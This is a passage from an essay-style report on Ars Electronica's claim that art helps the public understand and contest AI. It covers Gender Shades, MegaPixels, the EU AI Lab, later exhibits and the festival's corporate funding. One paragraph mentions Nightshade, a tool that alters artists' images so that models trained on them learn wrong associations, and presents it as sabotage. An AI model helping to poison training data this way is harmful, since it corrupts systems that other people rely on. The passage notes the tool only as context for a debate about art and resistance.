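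Ars Electronica's *AI Lab*, an online archive, describes this as "obvious discrimination" and cites faulty or incomplete training data as one cause. The study mattered because the discrimination wasn't obvious. Each program was right about 88% to 94% of the time overall, and the failure appeared only when Buolamwini and Gebru separated the results by sex and skin type together.

All three companies released new versions within months. When Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini tested them in a follow-up published in January 2019, the error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. Amazon's program, which the original study had not covered, misclassified 31.4% of darker-skinned women. This suggests that public embarrassment helped, although nobody knows how Amazon would have scored a year earlier. In June 2020 IBM left the general facial recognition business,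 and Amazon and Microsoft suspended sales to American police. The protests after the murder of George Floyd and years of campaigning by civil liberties groups strongly influenced these decisions.

The Linz exhibition did not cause the corrections, because the companies had made them before it opened. Buolamwini had also testified to the US Congress five days before the opening. The companies were responding to a published test that named them and gave numbers they could check, and to the press coverage that followed. A museum could then usefully explain the result to people who would never read the paper.

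Art also played a part. Buolamwini had found the problem while building an interactive mirror at MIT, when face-tracking software failed to detect her until she put on a white mask. In 2018 she also made *AI, Ain't I a Woman?*, a spoken-word video in which commercial programs misread the faces of famous Black women. A creative project raised the question, measurement made it hard to dismiss, and a performance helped spread it. This account of what artists can do is more convincing than the second opinion, though it again depends on an artist who was also an engineer, as Stocker and Hörtner were.

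*MegaPixels*, by the artists Adam Harvey and Jules LaPlace, had a similar effect. They investigated where the photographs in face-recognition datasets come from and who uses them. In June 2019, after the *Financial Times* reported on Harvey's research, Microsoft took down a collection of some ten million face photographs, though copies were already circulating. The work was on show in Linz at the time, but again it reached the company through publication rather than the exhibition.

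### The AI Lab and Europe's "human touch"

Both works were also part of the European ARTificial Intelligence Lab, which ran from 2018 to 2021. Ars Electronica coordinated 13 cultural institutions in the lab, including Waag in Amsterdam, Science Gallery Dublin and Krpan's gallery in Ljubljana. The lab received money from the EU's Creative Europe programme and the Austrian government. It aimed to bring AI to ordinary citizens and art audiences, and to look beyond its technology and economics to its cultural, psychological, philosophical and even spiritual sides.

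Ars Electronica lists four residencies of its own, and the pandemic moved much of their work online. Anna Ridler and Caroline Sinders worked with the Edinburgh Futures Institute on a project called *AI isn't Artificial but Human*. The other artists went to an observatory in Leiden, a university museum in Buenos Aires and the SETI Institute in California, which searches for life beyond Earth. Stocker had warned that research was moving into a few companies, but none of these residencies placed artists in the companies that make commercial AI. The choice had some merit, because artists inside those companies would have had better access but less freedom.

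Sinders also showed that artists could act on biased data as well as criticize it. For *Feminist Data Set* she held workshops where people collected essays, interviews, artworks and books as training material. Participants had to decide what belonged in the collection, a decision most people never see being made. The collection was tiny compared with the 40 gigabytes of text used to train GPT-2, which limited it as a remedy.

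Roberto Viola, head of DG CONNECT, the European Commission department behind STARTS, supported the idea. After visiting the festival, Viola (2018) wrote in *The European Communication on AI has laid out an ambitious plan* that AI "made in Europe" should stand out for its "human touch". It should serve human needs and enhance people's abilities without replacing them. He thought artists would be decisive because they play with technology while staying critical of its drawbacks, and help citizens to think critically too. He gave the example of social media, where artists had raised concerns about privacy and surveillance long before the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consultancy obtained the data of millions of Facebook users.

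Viola and Stocker both want critical thinking, but for different reasons. Viola called the human touch a "differentiating factor" and said that Europe's artistic potential would help it in the global AI race. His plan could succeed even if the public learned nothing, as long as artists improved the products, while Stocker's could succeed if people understood a product well enough to reject it. In the 2019 catalogue, Stocker asked readers to focus on what they want to do with technology, not only on what it makes possible.

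Face recognition shows how the two aims diverge. The corrections after *Gender Shades* gave the software something like a human touch, since it worked better for people it had failed before. But a program that recognises everyone equally well is also better for surveillance, and somebody still has to ask whether the police should have it. An official who wants Europe to win the AI race will find it easier to welcome these corrections than to welcome artists who think Europe should stay out of the race.

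Ars Electronica did not emphasize the difference. In 2019 it invited Viola to speak on two panels, one on bias and one held with the Upper Austrian Chamber of Commerce. Ars Electronica's *Humanizing AI Conference* describes the second panel's topic as how "the leading developers" can keep AI humane, fair and responsible. Stocker's catalogue for the same festival warned against leaving the matter to technology companies.

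### What visitors learned

Ars Electronica's descriptions of "Understanding AI" explain what visitors could do there, and its records of the AI Lab list events and dates. Neither shows whether people left with a better understanding of AI. Measuring that would require testing them before and after the visit, and preferably again some months later.

The 2021 festival included an experiment on its visitors. Johannes Kepler University in Linz built an artificial forest where people hunted for mushrooms to make a goulash. A tablet app told them which mushrooms were edible, but, like real AI, it could be wrong. Benedikt Leichtmann and colleagues reported the results in a later paper. Some of the 328 participants saw only the app's verdict, while others also saw visual explanations of how the app had reached it. Those who saw the explanations judged the mushrooms better and made better decisions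 about which to pick, but their trust in the app was not significantly different.

People who could see some of the system's reasons used its advice more wisely, which is good evidence for legibility. The result is not evidence that art helped, because both groups walked through the same forest. Testing Stocker's claim would have required giving the same explanations to a third group in an ordinary room.

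## The argument since generative AI, 2022 to 2026

A few months before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Petra Paterno interviewed Stocker for an Austrian journal on media education. The interview, *Wir leben in einer Zeitenwende* (2022), does not mention AI, so it is a useful record of what he believed just before generative AI became a mass product. When Paterno asked how art could resist technology's dominance, he told her to drop the false sense of inferiority. He said art can help people both understand and shape change through critical questions and unconventional ideas, and called it "world champion" at this. He was repeating the old claim that artists have a special gift, and he offered no more evidence for it than before.

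His emphasis had shifted since the 1990s, though, when he wanted people to move from user to creator. By 2022, he observed, practically any child could write texts, produce music and send films round the world, and the decisive question was what they meant to do with these abilities. Generative AI strengthens his point. Someone who types a sentence and receives a film has created something, but has no more control over the system than someone who watches the film. It is now easy to become a creator, but this has not put people in a position to decide what a technology does to them.

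When Austrian schools were about to introduce digital education as a separate subject, Stocker wanted pupils to learn that technologies are structures that shape a society as well as tools. He thought a little programming would do no harm, but compared the subject to history, which pupils don't study to become historians. After 27 years of running Ars Electronica, he also complained that society was lagging far behind in directing technology towards the common good, and that progress was much too slow for him. His complaint suggests that art's influence was still coming in the homeopathic doses he had described in 2001, though Ars Electronica alone can't be blamed for the state of the digital economy.

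### From panic to possibility

The next two festivals were titled "Who Owns the Truth?" and "HOPE". For the 2025 festival, "PANIC – yes/no", Stocker gave art the task of keeping fear from freezing the imagination. This task is more modest and more psychological than occupying new territory on society's behalf. It makes sense if people are so frightened or resigned that they have stopped thinking about alternatives. But people with good reason to fear a system may need a lawyer or a regulator more than they need art to help their imagination.

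*The role of art in times of change* (2025), an unsigned Ars Electronica article about the same festival, opens with the claim that art turns uncertainty into creative energy. That may be true for artists, who often like working with the unknown, but the article gives no evidence on whether it is true for visitors.

*The Falling City*, one of the works it presents, makes a better case. The artist Noemi Iglesias Barrios worked with the Knowledge Centre Data and Society and the League for Human Rights on an AI surveillance system for public spaces in Brussels that looks for love instead of aggression. The joke works like the map of white-collar crime that Ars Electronica showed in 2017. A viewer who wonders how a camera could recognise love will soon wonder how it recognises aggression, and who decided that it should look for that. Because a human rights organisation is involved, people who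 dislike the answer also have somewhere to take their objection, which few exhibits offer.

In his text for the 2026 festival, "Negotiating Humanity", Stocker wrote that the future is a space of possibilities, not a period of time. Ars Electronica explained in March that this meant fighting for technology that develops democratically and fairly instead of following profit and the power of platforms. It also meant preparing for a society in which people no longer get status and self-worth from work. Possibilities can be lost, so Stocker was promising less than in 2019, when he gave an assurance that people would always be in charge.

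Ars Electronica added that the disputed idea that AI systems will soon become conscious should prompt people to change how they treat other species and nature. That is a decent aim, but the argument does not address what people would owe AI systems if they became conscious.

The Ars Electronica Center museum also changed its approach for its thirtieth anniversary, deciding to focus on the present instead of speculating about the next technological leap. A new robotics area, due to open in mid-November, was to let visitors look under the shells of humanoid robots and question the manufacturers' marketing promises with the help of the Infotrainers. Like the Donkey Car, this design is promising because visitors examine the machine themselves instead of relying on what others say about it.

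Keeping up with the present proved difficult. In the same March announcement, Ars Electronica described AI agents, which carry out tasks such as answering emails or booking tickets for a person, as making their first and still rather clumsy excursions on to the internet. By October, more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up accounts for Meta's personal agent, Muse, in a month and a half, according to the company's chief executive, quoted in CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026). So when the Center planned to let visitors play with an agent from November, many of them would already have encountered one. The plan could still be valuable if it shows visitors what a commercial agent does not display, such as which personal data it reads before it acts, or why it chose one seller over another.

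### A confident stranger

*Spot On* is a 2026 exhibit by Stefan Szeider, a computer scientist at the Vienna University of Technology. A visitor sits in front of a camera, and an AI model confidently describes the visitor's character.

A model that interprets pictures can detect things like age, clothes, posture and expression. It has also learned from human writing what people tend to say about someone who looks like that, and it can turn this into a fluent description without any information about how the person behaves. The description can therefore sound equally confident whether it is right or wrong. Visitors are unusually well placed to notice this because they know themselves. What they learn also applies to any system that gives a firm verdict on a job applicant or a suspect from a few seconds of video.

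The exhibit could also teach some visitors the opposite. In the late 1940s the psychologist Bertram Forer gave 39 students personality sketches that they thought were individual. They rated the sketches' accuracy at more than 4 out of 5 on average, then learned that they had all received the same one. A visitor who reads that they are warm but sometimes doubt themselves may likewise go home impressed by how well the machine understood them. Reading a stranger's portrait and finding that it fits just as well would help correct that impression, as would sitting down again in different glasses.

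In 2021, reporters at the Bavarian public broadcaster Bayerischer Rundfunk tested a program that assessed job applicants' personalities from video, and found that glasses, a headscarf or a bookshelf in the background could change the scores. A single session with *Spot On* cannot establish anything of that kind. It gives no error rate or comparison between groups of people, and it does not show whether any employer relies on such a system. *Gender Shades* was persuasive because it reported an error rate for each group. *Spot On* can usefully make people want to see such figures, but somebody else has to produce them.

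*Dancing Plague*, which won one of the Prix's second-tier awards in 2026, shows that artists can reveal more about a system when they have access to its inner workings. The duo 2girls1comp looked through the animation archive of the video game *Grand Theft Auto V* and found that the dance movements belonged almost entirely to female characters, many of them sex workers. Their modified version lets a player press a key to make all the male characters dance. The artists could find the assumption about men and women in the game's files and reverse it. Visitors to *Spot On* see only the model's output and have to guess at the assumptions behind it.

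### Forensic Architecture and the limits of art

In a signed statement that Ars Electronica (2026) published with the Prix winners in June, Stocker wrote that artists increasingly treat their work as active intervention as well as reflection. He added that art's ability to affect society was becoming more important than formal, aesthetic or individual positions. This would have confirmed the view of art purists who once found Ars Electronica too social. Competition entries are good evidence of what artists are trying to do, but not of whether their interventions work.

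One of the winners immediately tested how far he would take this. A five-member jury gave the Golden Nica for interactive art to *A Cartography of Genocide: Israel's Conduct in Gaza Since October 2023*, by the London research group Forensic Architecture. The group uses an interactive mapping platform and an 827-page report to document attacks on civilians, displacement and the destruction of civilian infrastructure, and to look for patterns in the Israeli military's conduct.

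Stocker acknowledged that the word "genocide" in the title would provoke strong and opposite reactions. Some people were outraged by the suffering of civilians in Gaza, and others saw the word as relativising the Holocaust. He asked when a war crosses the threshold to genocide, when resistance becomes terror and when criticism of the war becomes antisemitism. Art, he wrote, is "not the authority" to decide these questions or pass judgement. He respected the jury's decision but thought it should not go unchallenged, particularly from an Austrian perspective. He wanted people to discuss its implications openly, and said the purpose was not to take sides.

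But the work does pass judgement in its title, and it wouldn't be much of an intervention if it didn't. The two halves of Stocker's statement fit together best if an artwork may argue for a conclusion and supply evidence for it, while courts and the public decide what to make of it. *Gender Shades* had its effect this way. This reading also fits Stocker's view of AI, since he wanted artists to make a technology open to dispute and never said they should settle the dispute.

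His claim to neutrality is less convincing. An organisation that gives a work its highest award and then announces that the award needs contradicting has taken a position on it, if a mild one. Ars Electronica also responded through its festival programme, announced in August, which included a conference on antisemitism and other patterns of dehumanisation. The speakers included a political writer, a games developer and people from a shared Israeli-Palestinian cultural centre in Jerusalem. Ars Electronica called the festival an "infrastructure of negotiation", where people can work on conflicts without having to resolve them.

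On 20 September, after the festival, heise online's *Missing Link* (2026) reported that awarding prizes to politically charged works had set off debates about the role of art.

### Criticism from inside

In *Ars-Electronica-Festival 2026*, a review for the Berlin newspaper *taz*, Mustroph (2026) remarked that the festival had chosen as its motto nothing less than negotiating the future of humanity. In the headline, the newspaper asked whether readers would prefer criticism or sabotage.

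Stocker's term "intervention" could cover either criticism, which tells people what is wrong with a system but leaves it running, or sabotage, which tries to make it fail. One tool for sabotage is Nightshade, which computer scientists at the University of Chicago released in 2024. It lets artists alter their pictures so that a model trained on them learns the wrong associations. The festival included artists who sympathise with this kind of resistance. *Qwen Stefani Against Techfascism*, a work in pink illuminated lettering by Mediengruppe Bitnik, quotes a handbook against algorithmic control. But quoting a handbook in an exhibition is still criticism, and a festival devoted to negotiation needs the other side to keep taking part.

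In November, Hito Steyerl, who won that year's STARTS prize for artistic exploration, made a broader attack, aimed at the whole cultural sector and not at Ars Electronica. *Hito Steyerl* (Jung, 2026) quotes her in the *taz* interview as saying that the sector submits almost without friction to the platforms' drive to maximise attention. Her work also examines the economic dependence of art institutions, according to the Hamburg exhibition announcement *Hito Steyerl. Deine Mudda macht Show* (2026).

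Steyerl described her method as working from inside, with things and against them. Stocker could accept that as a description of what he hopes artists will do with technology. It also describes her part in the festival, whose organisers gave her a prize and listed her as a speaker at two conferences. The arrangement suits both of them, and it shows that Ars Electronica invites people who say unwelcome things about art institutions. But unlike an invited artist, who leaves after a few days, the organisers have to raise next year's money.

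### Who pays

The independence objection is based on that money, because Ars Electronica works with the companies whose technology it wants to open up and benefits from their support. The worry is that Ars Electronica will choose gentler questions without being asked, whereas the worry in the STARTS programme was that companies would use artists for their own ends.

Ars Electronica is open about these partnerships. Its anniversary history lists Honda's humanoid robot ASIMO, which came to Linz in 2010, and Daimler's self-driving concept car, which made its first European laps there in 2015. It also lists the GPT-2 installation with OpenAI and the Futurelab's illuminated drones, which the lab and Intel developed into the world's largest autonomous swarm. In 2022 Stocker mentioned workshops with BMW and the Japanese media company Nikkei. At the 2026 festival, the software company Dynatrace and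 a children's coding club ran an "AI wonderland" where visitors could form their own opinion on how and for what purposes to use AI, though apparently not on whether to use it.

Toyota's involvement is the most important current case. Its research and engineering company developed *Hello Worlds!* with the Futurelab, and the exhibition opened in the Center's main gallery in September 2026. Visitors use artistic prototypes and interactive installations to explore how intelligent systems change the way people communicate, perceive and think. The exhibition is part of a long-term research partnership called Future Humanity. Ars Electronica said in March that the project addresses the question "Who will we be?", which it calls more fundamental than how people want to live or which technologies they should develop.

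Asking who we will become may be deeper than asking which technologies to develop, but it is also much more comfortable for a carmaker. A public that discusses which technologies to develop might decide it wants fewer cars, or no robots in its homes, whereas discussing who it will become more or less assumes that the machines are coming. Stocker himself had questioned the need for self-driving cars in his example of art thinking. There is no sign that Toyota demanded the change of subject, and the Futurelab may have found identity more interesting. But the objection doesn't depend on Toyota having demanded it, because partners who get on well rarely need to make demands.

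The rest of the festival was much tougher on technology companies. A symposium called "Tech-Bro-Topia" criticised Elon Musk and Peter Thiel by name and described their visions of the future as anti-democratic. The prize exhibition dealt with the consequences of "techno-capitalist progress". A symposium on Toyota would be a better test of the festival's independence, because Toyota is a partner with an exhibition in the main gallery and is harder to criticise than billionaires with no such connection.

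Ars Electronica's defence is that its experiments were, and still are, possible only because it can have creative exchanges with every part of society. This is true as a claim about access, since no museum in Linz could have built a humanoid robot in 2010. But a critic can accept this explanation of why the work exists and still ask what the partners got in return.

Stocker gave a better answer in 2022, when he said that Ars Electronica had deliberately sat down between all the stools. This was sometimes uncomfortable, he said, but it left the organisation free to set its own rules for working together. Having many backers can protect an institution if it can do without any one of them. In 2026 the festival's backers were the city of Linz, the state of Upper Austria, the federal culture ministry, the EU and numerous sponsors and partner institutions, and Ars Electronica said it could not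 have held the festival without their money. To show whether it could lose one of them, it would need to set out how much of its income comes from public grants, tickets, sponsorship and commissions, and how much the largest company pays. The end of STARTS makes this more urgent, because Ars Electronica will depend more on companies' money unless another public source replaces the STARTS funding.

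Public money also brings pressures. The city owns Ars Electronica, and the mayor sat on the podium when it announced the Forensic Architecture award. The award stood, which is evidence that the jury was independent of the city. The Austrian foreign ministry co-organises another Prix category, Digital Humanity, and one of its officials was on the five-member jury. The jury chose a platform that reconnects Zambian objects in Swedish collections with their history. Nothing suggests that the ministry interfered, but it had little reason to oppose this choice.

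Politicians and sponsors also like to see that people came. Hickisch reported for the Austrian interior ministry that the 2025 festival had more than 122,000 visits, 684 events, 440 partner organisations, and 1,472 artists, scientists and activists from 83 countries. These are large numbers for five days in a city of just over 200,000 people. But somebody who came every day may be counted five times, and even if every visit had been by a different Austrian, only about one in 75 of the population would have attended.

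The record attendance of 2026 is hard to compare with the previous year's because the festival had moved from one main site to more than 40 venues in the city centre, according to Ö1's *Ars Electronica 2026* (2026). Someone who visited a church, a school and a museum could have been counted once or three times, depending on the method. Neither total measures what people understood, or whether they later refused a product, questioned an employer's software or wrote to a politician.
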